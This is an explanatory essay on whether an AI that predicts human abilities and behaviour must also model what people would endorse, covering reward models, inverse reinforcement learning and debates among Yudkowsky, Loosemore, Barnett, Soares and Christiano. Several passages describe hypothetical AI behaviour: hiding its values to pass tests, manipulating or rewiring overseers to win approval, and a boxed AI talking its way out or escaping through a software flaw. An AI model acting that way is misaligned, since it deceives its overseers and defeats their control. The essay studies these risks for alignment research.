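# Is predicting what humans could do easier than predicting what humans would endorse?

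## What exactly is being predicted in each case?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Much of this work depends on prediction, because a system meant to help people has to anticipate what they can do, what they are about to do, and what they would be glad or sorry to see done. A recurring argument in the field is that an AI able to model human skills and plans would have to model human values as well. Testing that argument requires separating these predictions first, because "could" and "endorse" each cover several different questions.

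### Four predictions about one person

Suppose a small town expects to spend more next year than it collects, and a draft budget closes the gap by putting off repairs to the water mains for two years. *Ability prediction* means predicting whether the town's treasurer could succeed at a task under stated conditions, such as balancing the books by Friday with a spreadsheet and last year's accounts. *Behaviour prediction* means predicting what she will do, such as whether she will send the draft to the council. *Approval prediction* means predicting how she would rate the draft if someone showed it to her today. *Reflective endorsement* is what she would stand by after learning more and thinking it through, for instance after a month with the engineers' report on the pipes.

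Any two of these can differ. The treasurer could work out what the delay will cost over ten years, but she will not, because the council never asks for that figure. She also knows how to hide the gap by counting next year's revenue early, but would give a budget that did so the lowest possible mark. Refinancing the town's debt is beyond her training, yet it may be the plan she would favour after a month's study. If the mayor has ruled out tax rises before the election, she may send in the draft even though she privately rates a version with a small tax rise higher. She renews the town's insurance with the same broker every year out of habit, though on reflection she would want competing bids. A draft she rates eight out of ten this morning may lose her support once she learns that one burst main would cost more than the delay saves.

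The treasurer must have been able to do whatever she does, at least in the thin sense that someone who rolls a six was able to roll one. Her abilities determine which actions are possible, and her wants partly determine which of those she takes. Psychologists similarly distinguish maximal performance, what people achieve at full effort, from typical performance, what they achieve on an ordinary day. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* (Kyllonen and Kell, 2018) cites a pooled estimate of 0.42 for the correlation between the two at work. Squaring it gives about 0.18, so maximal performance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in typical performance. Job performance reflects both skill and personality, and the figure does not isolate either one, but the correlation is much too low for a prediction of one kind of performance to replace a prediction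 of the other.

### What "could" leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general ability from specific ability, which also requires the opportunity to act, using the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability. On one influential account, context determines which sense of "can" a speaker has in mind. For example, Jane can ride her bike given the facts about Jane, but not given that someone has stolen it.

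Researchers who compare AI systems with people have to specify the conditions people work under, and their choices differ. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. Participants then worked under equal limits on computing and time. An AI system wrote their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task set the standard. For the RE-Bench tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), participants had eight hours and access to AI tools, which may have inflated their scores. The threshold for success was the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. The same person could meet that threshold and still fall short of a best-attempt standard. *STREAM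 (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires reports with a human baseline to state the time allowed and the resources available. It gives full credit only if they also describe how participants were motivated and how long they actually took.

Motivation complicates the comparison. A simple definition says that a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Keith Lehrer's counterexample of someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose it. Similarly, the treasurer may have all the skill she needs to deceive the auditors but be unable to bring herself to try. If "could" depends on what a person could bring herself to do, predicting her abilities partly involves predicting her values. The comparison is cleaner if ability means that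 she would succeed if she really tried, and whether she would try is treated as a question about behaviour.

### What "endorse" leaves open

How strongly a person endorses something depends on when she is asked, what she knows and how she reflects on it. The treasurer gives the draft an eight this morning and a three after the engineers' report. She settles on a six after a lawyer explains that paying for the repairs now would push the town's borrowing over its legal limit. Each answer is better informed than the one before, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Philosophers have proposed several ideal conditions for such reflection but do not agree on them.

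An AI could also try to track things other than endorsement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible goals. An AI could follow the treasurer's *instructions* to the letter, which risks giving her exactly what she asked for but did not want. It could follow her *expressed intentions*, so that it would not shut off the water when told to "cut costs". It could follow her *revealed preferences*, meaning those she has shown in her past budgets, or her *ideal* (or *informed*) *preferences*, meaning those she would have if she were rational and well informed. It could also serve her *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for her, or follow *values*, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as she or her society defines it.

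Predicting what people would do gives evidence of their revealed preferences. Gabriel's main objection to these is that people prefer things that harm themselves, prefer things that restrict or hurt others, and learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking on a link, which may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect their values. Reflective endorsement is closest to informed preferences. Following Hume, Gabriel observes that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, so predicting what people would endorse is different from finding out what is right. For example, a fully informed treasurer who reasons perfectly might still endorse a contract that enriches her cousin.

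Ability is not one of the six, and nobody proposes that an AI should serve whatever the treasurer is capable of doing. Her endorsement is a candidate for what the AI should try to satisfy, while her abilities matter to it as facts about the world, like the age of the pipes.

### What would settle a prediction

| Target | Observation that would settle it | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | One success under the stated conditions | Whether the success was luck; whether a failure shows inability |
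| Behaviour | What she does | What she would do on another occasion |
| Approval now | Her rating | Whether she would give the same rating next week |
| Reflective endorsement | None, straightforwardly | How much information and thought is enough |

If the treasurer balances the books by Friday, then she could do it. If she doesn't, that is only weak evidence that she couldn't, since she may have been tired or indifferent, and even a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. One success doesn't prove ability if it could easily have been luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once, but most people would deny that he has the ability to hit it. For tasks like this, the success rate over repeated attempts is better evidence. One success is enough for a task like balancing a full set of accounts, because no one is likely to do that by luck.

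Another practical advantage of ability tests is that the tester can create the evidence on demand. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* lists criteria for a test of maximum performance: the participants know someone is evaluating them, they accept that they should do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Kyllonen and Kell describe an intelligence test as a sample of intelligence itself, whereas a personality questionnaire gives only indirect signs of how someone usually behaves.

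A rating shows whether someone approves on the day they give it, but it is limited evidence of their lasting opinion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. On controversial cases, participants gave something other than their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, they almost never did so on uncontroversial cases.

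The deliberative poll is probably the closest thing to an observation of reflective endorsement. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the method. Researchers interview a random sample, bring the participants together for a weekend of discussion with each other and with policy experts, and then repeat the questionnaire. Eight Texas electric utilities ran such polls between 1996 and 1998, according to *Listening to Customers*, a retrospective on the project. The Texas Tribune (2013) reports that the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight events. At least 32 in every 100 participants must have changed their answer, so a system that predicted every first answer correctly and assumed the answers would not change would have been wrong about those people's final answers.

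Even so, the second questionnaire again measures what people approve of, now that they know more. A different panel of experts, or a month instead of a weekend, might have led them to different views.

### How machines learn from ratings and from behaviour

Approval prediction already has a standard tool, the *reward model*: a model that learns from human comparisons or ratings to output a score for how much people would approve of something. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual version. People see two answers to the same request and pick one. The model gives each answer a score, *r*, and treats the probability that a person prefers A to B as

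P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A gap of one point means that about 73% of choices should favour the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points means about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero and cannot be used to tell whether either answer is good. Similarly, Lambert points out that the chosen answer in the data is often just the better of those on offer, and every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

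In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, and finally train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics, rather than for human approval.

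*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. It assumes that the agent has a *reward function*, a rule that represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. The agent's *policy* is a full description of what it does in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in 2000, which is to infer the reward function that makes sense of a record of situations and the actions taken in them. Given twenty years of the treasurer's budgets, such a method would try to infer how much weight she puts on low taxes and on sound pipes. Many reward functions fit the same record, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points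 out that, in Gabriel's terms, inverse reinforcement learning aims at revealed preferences, while variants that try to correct for human biases can count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

### Three meanings of "easier"

One prediction may be easier than another because it takes less data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had a language model imitate each of 1,052 American adults. Given only a demographic profile, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers to a large survey of social attitudes. Adding a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%. The same additions did not improve predictions of what people chose in economic games with real money at stake, where the average error was 0.27 with the profile alone and 0.29 with the additions.

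"Easier" can also mean more accurate, but raw accuracy is a poor guide when people's answers waver. It is more useful to compare accuracy with the *noise ceiling*, the best any predictor could do given how much people disagree with each other and with themselves. Park and colleagues' participants repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers two weeks later, so the best simulations' accuracy of 72.8% looks strong, at about 92% of the maximum. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scored 59.3%. The best simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

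Repeat agreement is a conservative estimate of the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, at random each time. A predictor that always names the usual answer is right with probability *p*, while her own two answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.88, her answers agree only 79% of the time, but the best possible predictor is right 88% of the time. The same happens between people. For *TASTE* (2026), panels of five raters compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, and a single rater matched the panel an estimated 74.1% of the time. A model can beat that figure just by committing to an answer where a typical rater would hesitate, though *TASTE* treats anything above 78% as a likely sign of an error such as leaked test data.

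The ceiling on accuracy also depends on whose answer is being predicted. In the three controversial kidney cases of Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a predictor that knew only the majority view would have been right 53 to 72% of the time. One that knew each participant's usual choice would have been right 86 to 88% of the time. A score of 85% would be close to the best possible in those cases, but poor for predicting whether an experienced treasurer can add up a column of figures. No one has measured a ceiling for reflective endorsement, because no one has people's fully considered answers.

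A prediction may also be easier in the sense that it holds up better in new situations. Suppose the town's largest employer closes. Every budget the treasurer has rated was for a solvent town, so a model that predicted those ratings almost perfectly may predict poorly what she would accept now. Gabriel raises the same difficulty for revealed preferences, which give reliable information only about choices people face, and emergencies are rare. Predictions of ability can fail here too. The treasurer should still be good with spreadsheets after the closure, but nobody has seen how well she negotiates with creditors.

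## Why think that an AI that models people well must also model their values?

Knowing what a treasurer cares about makes it easier to predict her next budget. The argument that modelling people well requires modelling their values generalises from cases like this. Some writers on AI have concluded from it that a powerful AI would avoid certain disastrous mistakes, and others have concluded that teaching an AI human values would be easier than critics expected.

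Even if the argument works, it leaves open three possibilities. The AI might *understand* the treasurer's values, in the sense that its internal model contains the information. A rival for her job may have this understanding, knowing exactly which budgets she would hate and telling nobody. The AI might instead provide *a function that people can query*, so that anyone who describes a budget gets a reliable answer about how much she would value it. A hired consultant may answer such questions honestly without minding whether she gets what she wants. Or the AI might be *motivated* by her values and choose its own actions to further them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, stresses that understanding differs from a usable function, because an AI that merely understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent.

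### Could a powerful AI misread what people meant?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this self-contradictory. His argument runs as follows:

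1. An AI able to control the galaxy would be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent AI could tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.
3. So it would not fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An AI can tell two things apart and still have a goal that either would satisfy. In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the AI doesn't get to review its code and return it if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is weak, it cannot make microscopic smiley faces, so its trainers never mark one as a mistake. By the time it can, it is too late to correct it. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had shown only that some primitive systems fail, not that the problem is general.

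Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, tried to state the general problem. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of labelled photographs fits an enormous number of these sortings, including some that count microscopic smiley faces as smiles. Which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

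The counting shows that labels alone don't determine a concept, but not that a learning system will usually pick a bad one. Neural networks have since turned out to generalise much better than the essay suggests. As an example of naive thinking, Yudkowsky described trying to make a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games. DeepMind later trained a network on human games of Go and then on games against itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program.

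Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took a position between the two in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He argued that intelligence requires reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. It could still turn the world into smiling faces if that was its goal. On this view, Hibbard is right that the AI would know the difference, but knowing it would not guarantee that the AI tried to make people happy.

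Loosemore (2014) built a more elaborate version of the argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He criticised a scenario in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

1. A superintelligent AI would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. If it went ahead with the drip while its programmers protested, it would be treating its reasoning as infallible.
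3. No coherent and highly intelligent system could do both.
4. So a superintelligent AI would not go ahead with the drip.

Loosemore has good reason to say that the AI would know its limits. Its abstract concepts would have unclear boundaries, its probabilities would contain errors, and limited computing power would force it to cut some searches short. The weak point in his argument is the charge of infallibility. A reply headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that the AI could understand the protest, update its beliefs and carry on anyway, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want. Similarly, a tax accountant who uses a loophole knows that the legislature never meant to create it, but has no reason to doubt his arithmetic on that account.

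Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, summed up this reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". The genie is indifferent to what the person who gave it a goal intended, though, as Barnett points out, it cares a great deal about the goal itself.

Loosemore also asked why the AI couldn't contain code that checks its goal against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and replied that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore found that odd, because an AI that has to check before it acts should ask before rewiring anyone. The two men seem to have different instructions in mind. Yudkowsky's example was an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, which rewiring them would achieve. A rule against acting without prior permission would forbid the rewiring, if the AI really followed it.

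In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala describes a better argument that he found in Loosemore's work after long discussions with him. Programmers would test an AI on many increasingly open-ended requests before trusting it with anything important. They might ask it to stack blocks, then to write a sonnet, then to defend its choice of words. Each request requires some knowledge of what the programmer means. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would already have failed far easier tests. Sotala had earlier defended MIRI's view, but he accepted this criticism and agreed that many of the standard thought experiments are misleading.

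He still saw ways for things to go wrong. The AI might become very intelligent before anyone had finished teaching it, or hide its real values to pass the tests. It might also learn values that match human ones in every test but, once it is more intelligent, extend them in ways most people would reject. Bensinger raised a related problem in the comments on *Magical Categories*, that an AI might be clever enough to design a better AI before it understood human values. The better AI could understand them perfectly and still have whatever goals the less capable one gave it.

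So the argument from general intelligence is a convincing reason to think an AI would know what people value, at least if it has to understand ordinary requests. But the AI would be safe only if its goals also depended on that knowledge.

### Does manipulation require an understanding of values?

In the same comments, a user called TheAncientGeek made an argument based on persuasion. Suppose an AI's makers have "boxed" it, cutting it off from the world except for conversation.

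1. A boxed AI is dangerous only if it can talk someone into letting it out.
2. An AI that can do this must understand people well enough to grasp the hidden complexity of what they value.
3. So a boxed AI that does not understand human values is not dangerous.

The first premise is too strong, since an AI might also escape through a software flaw, which requires no understanding of people. The second is doubtful too. To get the town's money, a fraudster needs to know that the treasurer panics near deadlines and trusts emails from the mayor, but not whether she would still support the repair delay after studying the engineers' report for a month.

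Sotala describes speaking to someone who reported having no emotional empathy. Until fairly late in life, this person believed that people who cried or showed anguish were consciously playing for sympathy, and treated everyone else as a bit of a manipulator. The person was still socially successful, even charismatic. This is one person's account of their own life, but it shows how someone could influence people successfully with a badly mistaken theory of what those people feel.

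Yudkowsky argued more generally, in an exchange with Legg, that a manipulative AI has reason to predict what people will believe and do in response to each thing it might say. It has no reason to work out what they would want if they knew the truth, because the people it is dealing with don't know the truth and won't get time to reflect. He allowed that an AI that could do the first might need little more to do the second, but thought a manipulative AI would never have a motive to try. If he is right, skill at manipulation is good evidence that an AI can predict behaviour and some approval, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what people would endorse on reflection.

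### Does predicting a plan require knowing its goal?

Nate Soares of MIRI offered an argument about plans, which Jessica Taylor, then his colleague, paraphrased in an online discussion of proposals by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI that accurately predicts people's plans must have some method for working them out.
2. Simulating each person physically would take far too much computation.
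3. A more practical method is to infer what the person is aiming at and then plan towards the same goal.
4. So an AI that predicts plans well may contain both a model of human goals and a capable planner of its own.

Soares thought people could not rely on such a predictor unless they understood how its planning worked.

Someone discussing this with Taylor doubted that the predictor would need a special ability to plan. They thought an approximate model of how people think might be enough, and that a system could learn one from data, just as it can learn to predict the weather without a built-in ability specific to weather. Taylor replied that people constantly choose what to think about next. Someone working on a hard math problem breaks it into parts, and a system predicting their answer may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will waste computing time and miss the answer.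 Pattern recognition might be enough to predict what someone will say after a minute's thought, but it is less likely to work for two weeks of thought or for original research.

Their disagreement narrowed. Taylor accepted that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. Her remaining concern was safety. She described a predictor that is very good at planning towards objectives but mediocre at working out which objective the human has. It could predict plans well throughout training but, in use, occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

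For example, suppose the treasurer wants to keep the council's confidence, and the council has always wanted low taxes. An AI that learns from twenty years of her budgets infers that she wants taxes as low as possible. Its predictions will be excellent until the town elects a council that wants better services. Then it will produce a skilful budget that she would never have proposed, because it has a good model of what she can do but a poor one of what she is trying to do. Such an error can stay hidden for a long time, because many different goals lead to the same plans in familiar conditions.

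Taylor said that she was not completely convinced by the argument she was defending, and that a *very* accurate predictor would be safe. She worried about predictors that are only fairly accurate. Another participant suggested that training would correct many errors on its own, because for any model that plans badly in some respect, a similar model plans and predicts better, and the system will switch to it once it has seen examples that distinguish the two. Taylor answered that this depends on how the system searches. If predictors can differ in *N* yes-or-no respects, covering every combination takes 2^*N* predictors, but any one predictor can be changed in only *N* single steps. For twenty such respects, there are about a million predictors but only twenty single changes to any one of them. Correcting one bias at a time is therefore much easier than having to include the right predictor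 from the start.

None of this helps when the data contain no example that separates the right goal from the wrong one. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, even with a complete record of behaviour. The argument from plan prediction therefore supports only the conclusion that a good predictor of plans probably represents *some* goal that fits them. This need not be the person's actual goal, and she might not endorse even her actual goal on reflection.

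### Can an AI learn approval from ordinary behaviour?

Christiano had proposed agents that take whichever action their human overseer would rate most highly. Critics objected that ratings are expensive to collect, whereas evidence about human goals is plentiful. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replied that such an agent could use that evidence too.

1. An AI can observe a great deal of ordinary human behaviour, and learn a great deal about which actions lead to which outcomes.
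2. People act in ways that lead to outcomes they desire, and they approve of actions that lead to outcomes they desire.
3. An AI needs only a little approval data to confirm that these two generalisations hold.
4. It can then infer the desired outcomes mostly from behaviour, and use them to predict approval.

"Desired outcomes" are a latent variable: the AI never observes them directly, but infers them because they explain what it does observe. Christiano asks the reader to imagine trying to earn an alien overseer's approval. One simple strategy would be to watch how the aliens behave, work out what they seem to want, and help them get it. He adds that approving of something is itself an action, so the generalisation about approval is a special case of the one about behaviour. A person could work out both without seeing any ratings, and Christiano thinks a good predictor probably could too.

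This version is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of prediction because it explains how skill at one would carry over to the other. An AI could learn most of what it needs from twenty years of the treasurer's budgets, and five or six ratings might be enough to link the budgets to her approval.

It works only to the extent that the same desires drive what she does and what she approves of. An AI that inferred her desires directly from her behaviour would misinterpret her habitual choice of insurance broker and her decision to leave out the tax rise to please the mayor. Christiano allows for some error of this kind by treating the inferred goals as an approximation, which the agent should depart from when it predicts that people would object to the results. But to predict those objections, the agent needs evidence other than the behaviour that misled it, such as more ratings or what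 people say about their own habits.

Christiano also separates motivation from knowledge. His agent seeks approval because its designers train it to, and his argument concerns only how easily it could learn what will earn approval. He leaves open how an overseer could judge the actions of an AI much cleverer than she is, though he suggests letting her consult another AI of the same kind.

### Did GPT-4 supply a usable model of human values?

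By 2023 people could test some of these claims on a real system. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that March, could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

1. MIRI's researchers had expected two things to be hard: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.
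2. When people ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, its answers are nearly as good as an ordinary person's, and people can read them.
3. So GPT-4 comes close to supplying the function.
4. So at least that part of the problem is easier than they had expected.

Barnett's claim concerned the function that people can query. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of having thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand them. As evidence that MIRI had expected difficulty with that function, he quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

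Part of the dispute was over how to read *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The essay describes a machine that grants wishes by resetting time until they come true. A man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the machine moves her without keeping her safe. The machine also avoids any future in which the user presses its regret button, but this does not rule out a future in which a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. Barnett took the essay to mean that a wish is hard to specify because it has to contain so many of the judgements a person would make, and GPT-4 seems able to make most of those judgements.

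Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, and getting anything into an AI's preferences is much less straightforward than getting it into a predictive model. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, where the bearings might be part of the machine but were never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

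Soares engaged more with the claim about specification. He wrote that the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the results stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. Knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre, he said, was never the hard part. Barnett said that to whatever extent ordinary people can do the hard part, GPT-4 nearly can too, and asked Soares to name something that people could do and upcoming models could not. Soares replied that ordinary people *can't* do it directly, though sufficiently careful ones could do it indirectly, for instance by specifying a process of reflection instead of its outcome. His one prediction was that an upcoming model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with that kind of indirect approach if asked what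 superintelligent machines should do.

Another commenter objected that a very short program can already get a human judgement of what is good, by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Nobody thinks that this solves part of the alignment problem. But as someone else pointed out, a stranger on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. That makes Barnett's function more useful than the phone call, but the developers still have to make the system act on the answers.

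A more technical objection was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Suppose that training tends to produce simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 60 bits and an unintended goal that fits the training equally well takes 50, the unintended one is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. An AI that understands people better might need only 20 bits for the intended goal and 10 for the unintended one, which would leave the odds unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they show why better understanding need not make good motives more likely. The objection is compatible with Barnett's claim that people can now ask a machine about values and get sensible answers.

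On the historical question, Barnett has a reasonable case. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of building a friendly AI as "one of communication", because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". That claim is about the difficulty of conveying values to an AI, not just of making it care about them. Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. But Barnett's evidence covers ordinary questions about familiar outcomes, while Soares's test is what happens when a powerful system optimises for the answers.

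### Two meanings of "human values"

One participant in the debate suggested that the two sides were often talking past each other. Barnett and most of the commenters used "human values" for what people say when someone asks them what they value or what they would do. MIRI's researchers used it for something closer to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought things through. On Barnett's usage, anyone can find out about human values by asking GPT-4, or a passer-by. On MIRI's usage, finding out might take new moral concepts and arguments, which the participant thought about as hard as making new discoveries in science. (He was not sure that this second notion is coherent at all.)

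These are close to approval prediction and reflective endorsement, and the difference explains much of the disagreement. It also explains why more examples would not necessarily help. *Magical Categories* uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether withdrawing her life support would be murder. No one then was breathing with such severe brain damage, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures. Her case raised a new moral question, and people had to think about it before there was an answer for an AI to predict.

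Barnett answered that many uses of AI don't require the more demanding kind of knowledge. To cure cancer without killing the patients, an AI needs to know which side effects people would obviously reject, but not what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Yudkowsky had himself recommended building AIs for limited tasks before anything more ambitious. Barnett also quotes him as saying that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that current techniques aren't enough even to get an AI not to kill everyone. If that is the standard, the ordinary meaning of "human values" covers most of what the AI has to know, and the remaining difficulty is getting it to act on that knowledge.

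### From knowing to caring

Knowing someone's aims does not by itself create a motive to further them. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the comparison with natural selection misses an important difference. Natural selection could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing early in its training, so it has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers do most of their work on its behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that a model can have these concepts without being moved by them, but he thinks having them so early makes them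 more likely to shape its motives. This also weakens Bensinger's argument about timing, because he assumed that programmers would have to fix an AI's goals before it could understand what they meant.

The argument needs a premise like that to reach a conclusion about what an AI will do. The premise can hold to varying degrees, and developers might strengthen it by rewarding the behaviour they want or by having the system consult a model of human values before it acts. The evidence about current models is hard to interpret. One commenter in the Barnett debate asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely *predicts* human preferences and does not share them, since nobody understood its internal workings well enough. The same ignorance makes it hard to infer good motives from good answers. Models also sometimes act against what they correctly predict people want.

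Carlsmith expects the motives of AIs built with current methods to remain strange in important ways. This worries him less than it worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because he would rather have an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power than one that people could trust to run the world according to its own values. He thinks an AI of the first kind could be safe even with motives that are far from perfect. It could help the treasurer without knowing what she would endorse after a month's study, but it would still need a good idea of what she means by her instructions and what she would forbid if asked today.

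## Would perfect prediction of behaviour reveal what people value?

The treasurer's past budgets are limited evidence of what she wants, partly because they cover only situations the town has been in. Christiano posed the *easy goal inference problem* to see whether a complete record would be enough. Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI doesn't have to predict the person's behaviour, so its only task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open.

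### Why a more accurate model leads only to imitation

Suppose an AI predicts the treasurer's budgets perfectly and uses its predictions to write budgets for her. It will write exactly what she would have written, including the insurance contract she renews out of habit. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a human only lets an AI mimic that human.

To do better than she does, the AI has to know which of her choices were mistakes. Suppose she always budgets 20% too little for repairs. The AI should correct the figure if it is a mistake, but leave it alone if she doesn't care much about the pipes. Both explanations predict the same budgets, so training the AI to predict more accurately won't help it tell which is right. Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair" because it determines which parts of her behaviour the AI keeps and which it discards.

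He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains. Drivers mostly take sensible routes, and an AI can treat the exceptions as random noise. He doubts such models will work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

### Three explanations of a slice of cake

Suppose the treasurer eats cake rather than fruit every evening, and an AI has to decide which of the two to buy for her. To explain her choice, it needs a reward function and a *planner*, meaning the process, with all its biases and limits, that turns what she wants into what she does. At least three combinations fit:

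| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | 1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward | Cake |
| She prefers fruit but is weak-willed | −1 | 1 | Gives in and picks the lower reward | Fruit |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Eats cake out of habit | Whichever is cheaper |

All three explanations predict cake every evening with certainty, so watching her for longer doesn't help tell them apart. If the AI starts out 60% confident that she likes cake and 40% confident that she is weak-willed, it should have the same confidence in each after a thousand evenings of cake.

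If she likes cake and the AI buys fruit, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, which is the largest possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The loss is also 2 if she is weak-willed and prefers fruit but the AI buys cake. If she has no preference, neither choice causes a loss. If the AI starts with a 60% probability that she likes cake and a 40% probability that she prefers fruit, buying cake has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and buying fruit has one of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The AI should therefore buy cake, but only because of the probabilities it started with.

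An AI with no initial odds on which she prefers could choose so as to limit its worst-case expected loss. If it buys cake with probability *q*, its expected loss is 2(1 − *q*) if she likes cake and 2*q* if she prefers fruit. The larger of these is smallest when *q* is one half, so the AI would toss a coin and have an expected loss of 1 whichever she prefers.

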